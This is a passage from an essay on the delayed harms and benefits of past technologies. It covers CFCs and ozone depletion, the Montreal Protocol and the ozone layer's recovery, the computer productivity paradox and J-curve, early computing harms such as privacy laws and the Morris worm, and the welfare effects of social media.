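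The totals are less exact than they look. The worst-affected people were young children before the surveys began, so their blood lead had to be estimated. The curve comes from observational studies, and any error in it would affect the figures for every age group. Petrol did not cause the entire loss, because lead also came from paint, pipes and food. The pattern over time is more reliable, because estimated blood lead rose and fell with the use of leaded petrol.

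Most experts did not accept that low-level lead harmed children until the late 1970s and the 1980s, about fifty years after leaded petrol came into wide use. Drivers had benefited from it since 1923. Clark's warning came before 1923, but he could not have known that the worst damage would be to children's brains.

Much of Europe phased out leaded petrol by 2005, but many poorer countries took longer. The World Health Organization and the UN Environment Programme led the campaign to end its use in the remaining countries, according to the 2022 review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and soils near old roads still contain lead that cars emitted decades ago.

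## CFCs and the ozone layer

Household refrigerators in the 1920s used sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or ammonia as refrigerants. All three are poisonous, and methyl chloride and ammonia can also burn. In 1928 and 1929 methyl chloride leaking from refrigerators killed at least ten people in Chicago. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had developed leaded petrol, to find a safer gas. His team chose CFC-12, whose molecules each contain one carbon, two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it.

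The first benefit of CFCs was safer refrigerators, and buyers got it immediately. Given what was known in 1935, an inspector comparing refrigerators would have been right to recommend the ones that used CFCs. Manufacturers soon found other uses for the gases, in car air conditioning, spray cans, plastic foam and the cleaning of circuit boards. By 1974 they were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12.

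### Why no user could notice

CFCs are safe indoors because almost nothing reacts with them, but the same property makes them dangerous higher up. They don't dissolve in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the ground is too weak to break them apart. So they mix through the lower air and, over several years, drift up into the stratosphere, the layer that begins 10 to 15 kilometres above most of the Earth. About 90 per cent of the atmosphere's ozone is there (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, *Stratospheric Ozone*, 2026). Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, and it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

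Above about 25 kilometres, CFCs meet ultraviolet light that the ozone below would have blocked. The damage then runs in a cycle:

1. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off a CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. A loose oxygen atom pulls that oxygen away again and frees the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

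The net result is O₃ + O → 2O₂. The chlorine atom is unchanged and returns to the second step. It can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound and eventually washes out of the air, so a few parts per billion of chlorine can matter.

A person who used a spray can in 1960 might have contributed slightly to a stranger's skin cancer on another continent forty years later, but no doctor could have traced the cancer to the can. Thinning ozone affects everybody, so researchers had no unexposed population for comparison, unlike Patterson, who could compare lead levels in modern people with those in mummies.

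### A warning from theory

The British scientist James Lovelock had invented a detector that could find CFCs at a few parts per trillion. On a voyage from Britain to Antarctica in 1971–72, he used it to find CFC-11 in the air all the way. The atmosphere held roughly as much of the gas as industry had ever made, so hardly any had broken down. Lovelock wanted to use the gas to track winds. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard", which was true as far as breathing it was concerned.

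Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's results and wondered where the gas would end up. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, found that the processes that normally remove chemicals from the air, such as rain, sunlight and reactions with other gases, did not work on CFCs in the lower atmosphere. They concluded that ultraviolet light would break CFCs down in the stratosphere and release chlorine. Their argument appeared in *Nature* in June 1974, with an estimate that CFCs last between 40 and 150 years. They calculated that if output stayed at the level of the early 1970s, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 per cent of its ozone.

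Long-lived gases such as CFCs build up in the air over decades, which delays their full effect. If users release *E* tonnes of a gas each year and the gas lasts τ years on average, the air holds *E*τ(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) tonnes after *t* years. With τ at 100 years, roughly the figure for CFC-12, the air after 40 years of constant emissions holds only a third of the amount it would eventually reach. Waiting to see the full damage would therefore mean committing to most of it. The European Environment Agency likewise describes the ozone and asbestos cases as decades-long "pipelines" of harm that were in place before anyone acted.

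The agency dates the warning to 1974 but concedes that people may have missed important earlier clues. One came from Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who had worked out the chlorine cycle shortly before while studying rocket exhaust, but had not identified a large source of chlorine. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as such a source, and products containing them were already in most American bathrooms.

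Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but researchers could check the steps of the argument. In 1975 they used balloons to collect stratospheric air and found that CFC concentrations fell with height about as fast as the theory predicted. A year later James Anderson of the University of Michigan detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle. These results confirmed that the reactions were happening, but did not show how much ozone they would destroy.

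### Spray cans and objections

Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and the CFCs in them were easy to replace. Deodorant makers could switch to pumps, roll-on sticks or propellants such as butane. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before any law required it, and the household products firm S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975. Oregon passed the first ban that year. The federal government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, four years after the *Nature* paper, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community only froze its capacity to make CFCs and asked for a 30 per cent cut in their use in sprays.

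These bans are the only case so far in which governments restricted a product because of predicted damage, before anyone had measured it. They applied to a use that most people considered trivial. CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world output was close to its 1974 peak again.

The manufacturers first objected that the theory was unproven. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Asking for evidence was fair, but the promise left DuPont to decide when the evidence was good enough.

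Volcanoes and sea spray put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs do, as sceptics also pointed out. But that chlorine is in forms that dissolve in water, and rain removes nearly all of it before it can reach the stratosphere.

The most damaging objection rested on the scientists' own estimates. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The estimates changed because laboratories kept remeasuring the speeds of the chemical reactions involved. An official reading them in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking. DuPont had already stopped most of its research on CFC substitutes around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely.

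### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. Its instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, compares sunlight at wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths it absorbs weakly. The results are in Dobson units, and a hundred units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. In the 1960s Halley had about 300 units each October, the Antarctic spring. By 1984 the October level had fallen by about 40 per cent.

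Joe Farman, who ran the ozone measurements, doubted them at first. He sent out a newer instrument, which gave the same result, and found a smaller drop in ozone at another British station about 1,600 kilometres further north. He published the findings with Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin in May 1985. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had measured very low ozone at Syowa station in 1982, but his presentation at a 1984 conference attracted little notice.

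An American satellite, Nimbus 7, had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978 without anyone reporting a hole. NASA kept the low readings, contrary to the popular story that its computer threw them away, but its software flagged anything below 180 units as a probable error because nobody had ever seen values that low. In 1984 Pawan Bhartia and his colleagues noticed that the flagged readings clustered over Antarctica. They compared them with readings from the American station at the South Pole, which was mistakenly reporting about 300 units, so the satellite seemed to be wrong. By the time NASA had resolved the discrepancy, Farman's paper was in print. The satellite data then showed that the loss covered an area the size of the continent.

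The data on both lead and ozone existed before anyone believed them. A contaminated baseline had misled researchers studying lead, while the obstacle with ozone was an assumption built into the software.

Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but nobody had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. The theory implied a loss of a few per cent over decades, greatest at about 40 kilometres. The hole instead opened within weeks each spring and at a much lower altitude, because of reactions on polar stratospheric clouds that the models had left out.

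In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex seals off the air inside it. That air cools to about −78°C, cold enough for clouds to form even in the dry stratosphere. Most stratospheric chlorine is normally held in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. These react on the surface of the cloud particles to form chlorine gas, while the nitrogen stays in the ice as nitric acid and so cannot recapture the chlorine. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms. Free oxygen atoms are scarce in the weak light, so the third step of the ordinary cycle hardly runs. Instead, two ClO molecules combine, and sunlight splits the pair, freeing both chlorine atoms. The net reaction is 2O₃ → 3O₂, and it can remove nearly all the ozone at some heights. The Arctic is usually warmer and loses much less ozone.

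Susan Solomon, a chemist at the American government agency NOAA, and her colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986. Other scientists attributed the ozone loss to the solar cycle, or to winds that carried ozone-poor air up from below. In August and September 1987 a NASA research plane flew from southern Chile into the vortex. As it crossed the edge, ClO rose sharply and ozone fell, which neither rival theory explained.

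### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol opened for signature on 16 September 1987, while the research aircraft were still flying, and 24 countries and the European Community signed. The formal case for the treaty rested on the older theory, although the unexplained hole must have made it easier for governments to win support at home. The treaty froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and required industrial countries to halve them by 1998.

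That was too little, as a simple calculation shows. In the mid-1980s the air held roughly 8 million tonnes of CFC-12. The gas has a lifetime of about 100 years, so about 1 per cent of it, or 80,000 tonnes, was breaking down each year, while users were releasing more than 400,000 tonnes. Emissions had to fall by about 80 per cent just to stop the amount from rising.

In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere's populated latitudes, by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969, and that CFCs were probably responsible. Earlier that month DuPont's chairman had told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, but nine days after the panel reported, the company announced it would stop making CFCs. If 1988 is the date of accepted evidence, the detection lag was about fifty years, counted from the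 first wide use of CFCs in the 1930s. The action lag was minus ten years for American spray cans and about one year for the treaty's first limits, which applied from 1989.

Members tightened the treaty quickly, agreeing in 1990 on a complete phase-out in industrial countries by 2000 and in 1992 moving the date to 1996. They could do this because adjustments to the schedule for gases already on the list bind every member without a new ratification, whereas each country must ratify an amendment. The 1987 text therefore only had to be good enough to get agreement. Every country has now joined. Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty.

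### What made it quick

Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could control production at a small number of factories without policing hundreds of millions of refrigerators. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out lost its suppliers or its customers.

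Substitutes were available or close to ready. DuPont and its British rival ICI restarted their research once regulation looked likely, and they could expect to sell the new gases for several times the price of the old ones. Some historians think this explains why DuPont changed its position. It probably explains part of the change, but DuPont was still resisting deep cuts in early March 1988, about two years after it had resumed work on substitutes, so the new evidence must also have had some influence.

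The treaty's estimated benefits also exceeded its costs by an unusually wide margin. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, nearly all from preventing skin cancer deaths. The estimated benefits were more than $1 trillion even if the United States had acted alone. These estimates depend heavily on the value given to future lives, but no plausible change in that value would make the costs exceed the benefits.

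Manufacturers had predicted severe disruption. Their lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, warned that American equipment worth about $135 billion depended on CFCs. Most owners either converted that equipment or kept it until it wore out. Electronics firms, which had called CFC solvents essential, found that they could clean circuit boards with water or solder them in ways that needed no cleaning. The Canadian telephone maker Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million in solvent and waste costs.

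Poorer countries had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators too. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs of switching away from CFCs. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years.

The substitutes caused a problem of their own. The first replacements, HCFCs, still destroy some ozone. The next, HFCs, destroy none but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the treaty's members are now finishing the HCFC phase-out while cutting HFCs under an amendment they adopted in Kigali in 2016. The amendment will avoid an estimated 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). CFCs had unusually few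 producers and unusually close substitutes, which limits the treaty's value as a model for AI.

### The slow repair

Ozone-depleting gases in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, about eleven years after the first limits in 1989. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). At that pace, the rest would take another fifty years. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. That would make the unwinding lag over Antarctica 77 years, from 1989 to 2066. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific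 Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The delay is mostly due to how long CFCs stay in the atmosphere. CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 52 years, so after 25 years without emissions 62 per cent of it (e^(−25/52)) would remain, as would 78 per cent of CFC-12. Old refrigerators and insulating foam also still leak CFCs put into them decades ago.

Single years are a poor guide to the trend. NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* (2026) defines the hole as the area south of 40°S with less than 220 Dobson units. At the height of the 2025 season, the hole averaged 18.7 million square kilometres, the fifth smallest since 1992. The WMO (2026) measured both the area and the missing ozone, which peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010.

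NOAA (2026) reported in November that the hole had averaged 25 million square kilometres over the same weeks a year later, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The increase was due to weather. Large atmospheric waves that normally rise from below and disturb the vortex were weak in August and September, so the cold area was bigger. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 holes was 6.3 million. Weather can therefore change the hole's size from one year to the next by more than the treaty has reduced it since 2000, and someone who looked only at 2025 and 2026 would wrongly conclude that the recovery had reversed.

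In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) simulated the months and heights at which ozone should recover first if falling chlorine was the cause. They found that pattern in satellite records, with 95 per cent confidence that natural variation did not explain it.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes, as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore roughly nineteen times what they would have been with constant use and the assumed leak rate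 (2.63 × 7.2).

Reimann and colleagues expect this to delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, to about 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come in about 2066, whereas the 2022 assessment gives 2040 for most of the world. The dates probably differ because the first is for chlorine and bromine in the air returning to 1980 levels and the second is for ozone. Ozone will return to its 1980 level sooner because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone there.

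### Watching the air

Atmospheric measurements provide a check on the production that factories report. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling more slowly since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Somebody was making it illegally, and researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the new gas to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions dropped again by 2019. The same method has now shown a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas.

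Tracing an emission source requires a monitoring station downwind of it, and large parts of the world have none. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the number of ground stations tracking the ozone layer itself was also falling, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Satellites cover the whole planet, but the confusion of 1984 showed how much their readings depend on reliable ground instruments. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations, mainly in the Global South, for measuring the gases it controls. They agreed that the gaps mattered but could not settle the terms for host countries, and they adopted no decision.

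## Computers and the productivity paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, in a review of a book about American manufacturing, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to Triplett (1998), *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, American output per hour grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, and total factor productivity by 1.9 per cent. After 1973 the rates fell to 1.1 and 0.2 per cent. David gives still lower rates of 0.83 and 0.11 per cent for 1988 to 1996, when companies were putting computers on most office desks.

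Individual firms had been gaining from computers for decades. The British catering company J. Lyons ran its first office program in 1951, on a machine it had built, and soon cut the time needed to calculate one employee's pay from eight minutes to a second and a half.

Solow's remark combines two questions that are easier to answer separately: why productivity growth slowed after 1973, and why computers did not speed it up again. The slowdown began when few firms had many computers, so computers are an unlikely cause. The economist Zvi Griliches called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem".

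### The surge and the fade

Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 1.6 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s and nearly 2.7 per cent a year in the second. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimated how much of the change came from information technology, using growth accounting, the method Crafts applied to steam.

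The method calculates how much computers contributed to economic growth by multiplying their share of national income by the growth rate of the computer stock. That share can't be observed directly, so the method estimates it from the return a computer must earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer had to earn about 68 cents a year for every dollar of its value, made up of 4 cents of ordinary profit, 30 cents to cover depreciation and 34 cents to cover the fall in computer prices. Even at that rate, computer hardware earned only 1.4 per cent of national income in the early 1990s. The stock was growing by 17 per cent a year, so hardware contributed about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

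By 1996–99 computer hardware was adding about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and hardware, software and communications equipment together were adding about 1.1. Oliner and Sichel attributed almost half a point of the rise in productivity growth to the wider use of this equipment, and another quarter of a point to more efficient manufacture of computers and chips. Together these two effects account for about two-thirds of the rise.

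Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, at first attributed all of the improvement in the underlying trend to computer manufacturing, which would mean that using computers had added nothing. Revised data raised his estimate of the improvement to about half a point, of which computer manufacturing explained only 0.3. The dispute was partly about how much of the boom was temporary, which nobody could settle in 2000.

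The surge lasted about a decade. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that American output per hour grew by only just over 1.5 per cent a year from 2004 to 2012. Information technology contributed 0.64 points of that, slightly less than between 1974 and 1995. Some of the drop was due to manufacturers moving abroad, since the share of American business output that came from making computers, chips and communications equipment fell by more than 70 per cent after 2000. The slowdown extended beyond the United States. In the lecture slides *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) counts 27 of 32 rich countries where productivity growth fell after 2004.

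The productivity surge came as the share of American workers using a computer at work approached half, about when David's arithmetic for electric motors would suggest. That share was about a quarter in 1984 and about half in 1997.

### Why the gains were hard to see

Some economists blamed the statistics. Banks and insurers were among the heaviest users of computers, and statisticians have trouble even defining what a bank produces. A cash machine that works at midnight benefits customers but adds almost nothing to measured output. Others suspected that official figures overstated output instead, because they count a much faster computer as a much larger quantity of equipment, even though people type letters on it no faster than before. Triplett replied that the buyer had paid for the extra capacity, whether or not it was useful. Mismeasurement certainly hid some gains, but it could explain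 the slowdown only if it had become much worse after 1973, and banks' output was already hard to measure before then.

The simplest explanation is that there were too few computers. In the early 1990s they made up about 2 per cent of business capital or less, so even a very high return on them could not have moved the national figures much. Oliner and Sichel argued this in 1994, and their later results support it, because the contribution of computers rose as the stock of them grew. This explains Solow's 1987 observation well. But as David objected, and Oliner and Sichel concede, it does not explain why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing.

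Computers may also have moved profits between firms without raising the total. American Airlines' reservation system, Sabre, used to list American's flights first on travel agents' screens, until regulators banned the practice in 1984. That won passengers for American at its rivals' expense, with no gain to the country. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, included this among the possible explanations for the productivity paradox in 1993. Three years later he and Lorin Hitt studied several hundred large firms and found that computers had raised productivity and benefited customers but not produced unusual profits. If firms had mainly been taking business from each other, the heaviest users of computers should have been more profitable.

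David's own explanation was that firms had to redesign jobs and retrain staff before computers made them more productive, much as factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors. The best evidence comes from another study by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, of 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, firms that bought more computers got roughly the gain that the cost of the machines would predict. Over five to seven years the gain was up to five times as large, which suggests that the firms had made other changes besides buying machines.

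### The J-curve

Reorganisation delays the benefit and distorts the measurement of productivity. Suppose a company decides to sell online, and its staff spend a year writing procedures and teaching customers to order in a new way. Statisticians count the staff's hours as an input but not the new procedures as an output, so the company seems less productive. Later the procedures help it sell more, and because nobody recorded them as an asset, its workers and machines seem more productive than they are. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this process and is named after the shape of the error over time, which dips and then rises.

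An earlier draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), gives a simple form of the relation. For one kind of equipment it is:

true productivity growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here *z* is the price of a unit of equipment and λ is that unit's full value to the firm, including the unrecorded spending that goes with it. So λ/z − 1 is the number of unrecorded dollars invested with each recorded one. *I* is the amount of equipment firms buy in a year and *Y* is national output, so zI/Y is the share of output spent on the equipment. The last bracket is the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the existing stock. When investment grows faster than the stock, firms create hidden assets faster than they use them, and measured growth is too low.

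Take an invented economy in which true productivity always grows by 1.4 per cent a year and firms invest three unrecorded dollars with each recorded one:

| Phase | Share of output spent on the equipment (%) | Growth of investment (%) | Growth of stock (%) | True minus measured growth (points) | Measured growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | 2 | 25 | 10 | +0.9 | 0.5 |
| Harvest | 4 | 2 | 7 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
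| Steady state | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.4 |

In the first row the error is 3 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.9 percentage points. An economist who saw only the last column would report a slump, then a boom, then a slowdown, although true productivity growth never changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to American data and estimated that by the end of 2017 total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures showed, because of unrecorded assets linked to hardware and software.

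This is a large correction, but it does not fit the history of the paradox very well. In the 2018 draft, the gap between true and measured productivity becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark, so hidden assets cannot explain what he observed. The official figures understated growth in the late 1990s, so that surge was larger than it looked and was not an illusion of the harvest phase. The correction also made the slowdown after 2004 slightly worse.

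The main criticism of the theory is that unmeasured assets can explain almost any delay. If productivity is disappointing, firms must be building hidden assets, and if it jumps, they must be using them. In 1999 Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, even used such reasoning to estimate that computers had reduced American growth since the mid-1970s. He assumed that installing computers disrupts firms. Oliner and Sichel objected that by his reasoning the costs of training and technical support should fall away once the investment boom ended, but even old computer systems need constant attention.

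Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they infer the size of the hidden assets from the stock market rather than choosing it to fit the delay, reasoning that investors will pay for a firm's procedures and skills even if accountants leave them out. A 2002 study found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The method does not always produce a large correction. For research and development, the correction was close to zero because firms' research spending had grown steadily for decades.

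That answers the charge that the theory fits anything, but the estimates are still loose. The standard error on the $12 was about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be from $4 to $20. Share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' enthusiasm, which was extreme in the late 1990s. For software, the draft had no matching data on individual firms and used a multiplier of 10 from the earlier work. The J-curve is good evidence that official figures are misleading during a build-up, but much weaker evidence of the size of the error.

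### The harms

The harms of computing do not follow a single order:

| Harm | Credible warning | First documented injury | Accepted evidence | First binding restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal records | 1966 | By 1970 | About 2003 | 1970 (Hesse) |
| Break-ins and malicious programs | 1972 | By 1983 | 1988 | 1973 (Sweden) |
| Loss of routine jobs and pay | 1950 | Unknown | 2000s, size disputed | None |

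Software could also injure people directly. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died. Its Canadian maker had removed the mechanical safety locks used in earlier models and relied on software instead. If an operator corrected a typing mistake within a few seconds, the machine could fire its full beam with the shielding out of place. The harm was acute, but it took about ten months to trace because the maker insisted that an overdose was impossible. A hospital physicist in Texas worked out how to reproduce the fault.

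### Data banks and the first privacy laws

In 1965 a committee of social scientists proposed that the American government combine its statistical files in one computerised data centre. At hearings in 1966, members of Congress and their witnesses warned that officials could use it to compile a file on every citizen, and the government dropped the plan. Their fear had some basis, since a former Army intelligence officer revealed in 1970 that the Army was keeping files, some of them on computers, on civilians who had done nothing but take part in politics.

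Still, governments began passing laws before most of the damage occurred. In 1972 Alan Westin, a legal scholar who had written a leading book on privacy, published a study for the National Academy of Sciences based on visits to 55 organisations. It found that computers had mostly sped up the organisations' existing record-keeping and had not yet led them to collect more intrusive information. By then the German state of Hesse had passed a data protection law for its public offices. Sweden followed in 1973 with the first national law, which required a licence for any computer file of personal information and made it a crime to tamper with computer records.

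The American Privacy Act of 1974 put into law principles that a government committee had drawn up the year before. It barred federal agencies from keeping secret files and required them to let people see and correct their records. Agencies also needed a person's consent to share a record, with some exceptions. Like the ban on CFC spray cans, the act restricted a technology mainly because of predicted harm.

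They may have discouraged governments from building the great central file that people feared, though the American one had died before any law passed. They largely missed what came later, for three reasons:

- **Who held the data.** The American act covered only federal agencies. In 2017 hackers stole the records of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company outside its scope.
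- **How many computers there were.** Sweden could license files while only large organisations owned computers. As small offices bought them too, the system became unworkable, and from 1982 Sweden required individual permits only for sensitive files.
- **What officials did with the exceptions.** One exception let agencies share records for a "routine use". From 1977 the government relied on it to compare welfare rolls with its own payroll in search of fraud, and Congress did not regulate such matching until 1988.

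Even where the 1974 act applied, it could not prevent theft. It required agencies to protect their records, but in 2015 the government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check files of 21.5 million people. The act did help the victims afterwards by letting them sue, and they won a $63 million settlement.

Lawmakers acted early, when computers were easiest to steer according to the Collingridge dilemma, so they wrote rules for the computing of 1973, when big institutions held a few large files. The principles behind those laws lasted better than the rules. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people the same rights to see and correct their records and applies them to companies.

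### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet. He had designed it to check whether a copy was already running on each machine. Administrators could have blocked it by faking a positive result, so he had one copy in seven install itself anyway. That proportion was far too high, and machines filled up with copies and slowed to a halt. Within a day the program had reached perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected.

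One of the weaknesses Morris used was a program that accepted more text than it had room for, so the excess overwrote the computer's instructions. A report for the US Air Force had described this kind of attack in 1972, but programmers went on writing vulnerable code for the next sixteen years. The worm was detected almost instantly, and Congress had already made unauthorised access a crime in the mid-1980s. Morris was the first person a jury convicted under the 1986 act. Within weeks of the worm, the Defense Department funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future attacks. None of this made software much safer, because the law punished intruders but not the companies that sold flawed programs.

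### Routine jobs and wages

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. Mass unemployment never came, but automation did hurt the pay and prospects of people whose work followed fixed rules, such as clerks and machine operators.

Early evidence that computers raised their users' pay was weak. In 1993 the economist Alan Krueger found that workers who used computers earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar workers who did not. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke then found that German workers who used pencils, or sat down at work, earned a similar premium. Pencils are unlikely to have raised wages that much, so computer users probably earned more mostly because they had better jobs.

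In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane devised a better test, based on the tasks people do at work. They reasoned that because computers follow explicit rules, they should replace people in routine work and help people who solve problems. In American data from 1960 to 1998, industries that adopted computers faster also cut routine work faster, and the shift could explain about 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for graduates after 1970. A year earlier, David Card and John DiNardo had objected to this kind of explanation because wage inequality rose mostly in the early 1980s, when inflation was eroding the minimum wage, and levelled off in the 1990s, when computers were spreading faster.

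Most economists now accept that computers reduced routine work, but they still disagree about how much of the rise in inequality computers caused. David wrote in 2000 that the disruption from digital technology had been at least as plain as the gains in efficiency. If computers did cause much of the change in pay, routine workers were losing ground to them some fifteen years before the productivity surge, much as handloom weavers lost ground before steam raised national output.

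## Social media

Mark Zuckerberg opened Facebook to Harvard students in February 2004. It spread to other American colleges in stages and opened to the public in September 2006, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Users benefited immediately, because they could find old classmates and share photographs for free. Five per cent of American adults used social media in 2005 and 79 per cent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*. The share reached half in 2011 in the Pew Research Center's surveys, whereas electric light had taken more than forty years to reach half of American homes.

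### Pricing a free service

National accounts leave out most of what users gain from social media, because users pay nothing for it. Advertisers pay, but statisticians treat advertising as a cost of making the advertised products. So social media has never produced a visible rise in productivity, and economists who want to value it have to find out how much money people would accept to give it up.

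*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) measured how much American Facebook users valued their accounts before the 2018 midterm elections. Each person named the lowest sum they would accept for deactivating their account for four weeks. The researchers could then make a random offer, and anyone whose price was at or below it received the full offer. Nobody could gain by lying, since overstating their price risked losing a good deal and understating it risked accepting a bad one. The median price was $100 and the average was $180. Multiplied by 172 million American users, the average implies a value of $31 billion for four weeks.

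The researchers then took about 1,700 people who had asked for less than $102 and randomly chose some of them to deactivate for that sum. Those who did gained about an hour a day, which they spent mostly offline, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also changed in other ways:

| Outcome after four weeks | Effect of deactivating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
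| Subjective wellbeing | +0.09 |
| Knowledge of the news | −0.19 |
| Polarisation of views on political issues | −0.16 |

People who left Facebook for the experiment were happier and less polarised but knew less about current events. The gain in wellbeing was small, at about 25 to 40 per cent of the typical effect of psychological treatments such as therapy. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group, and they now put a lower price on it. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual methods may overstate how much consumers gain from Facebook.

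Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found that the median American user wanted $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In later work with two colleagues, they estimated that counting Facebook's value to users would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. That is more than stationary steam engines added to British growth in any period before 1850, although the steam figures measure output rather than value to users.

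The amount people ask for to quit a platform may also reflect the disadvantage of being the only one to leave. Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and the average was $59. But the same students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. By this measure, most TikTok users would have been better off if the app did not exist, even though each was willing to stay. Social media therefore gave individual users an immediate gain, but whether they gained as a group is much less certain.

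### Privacy and bullying

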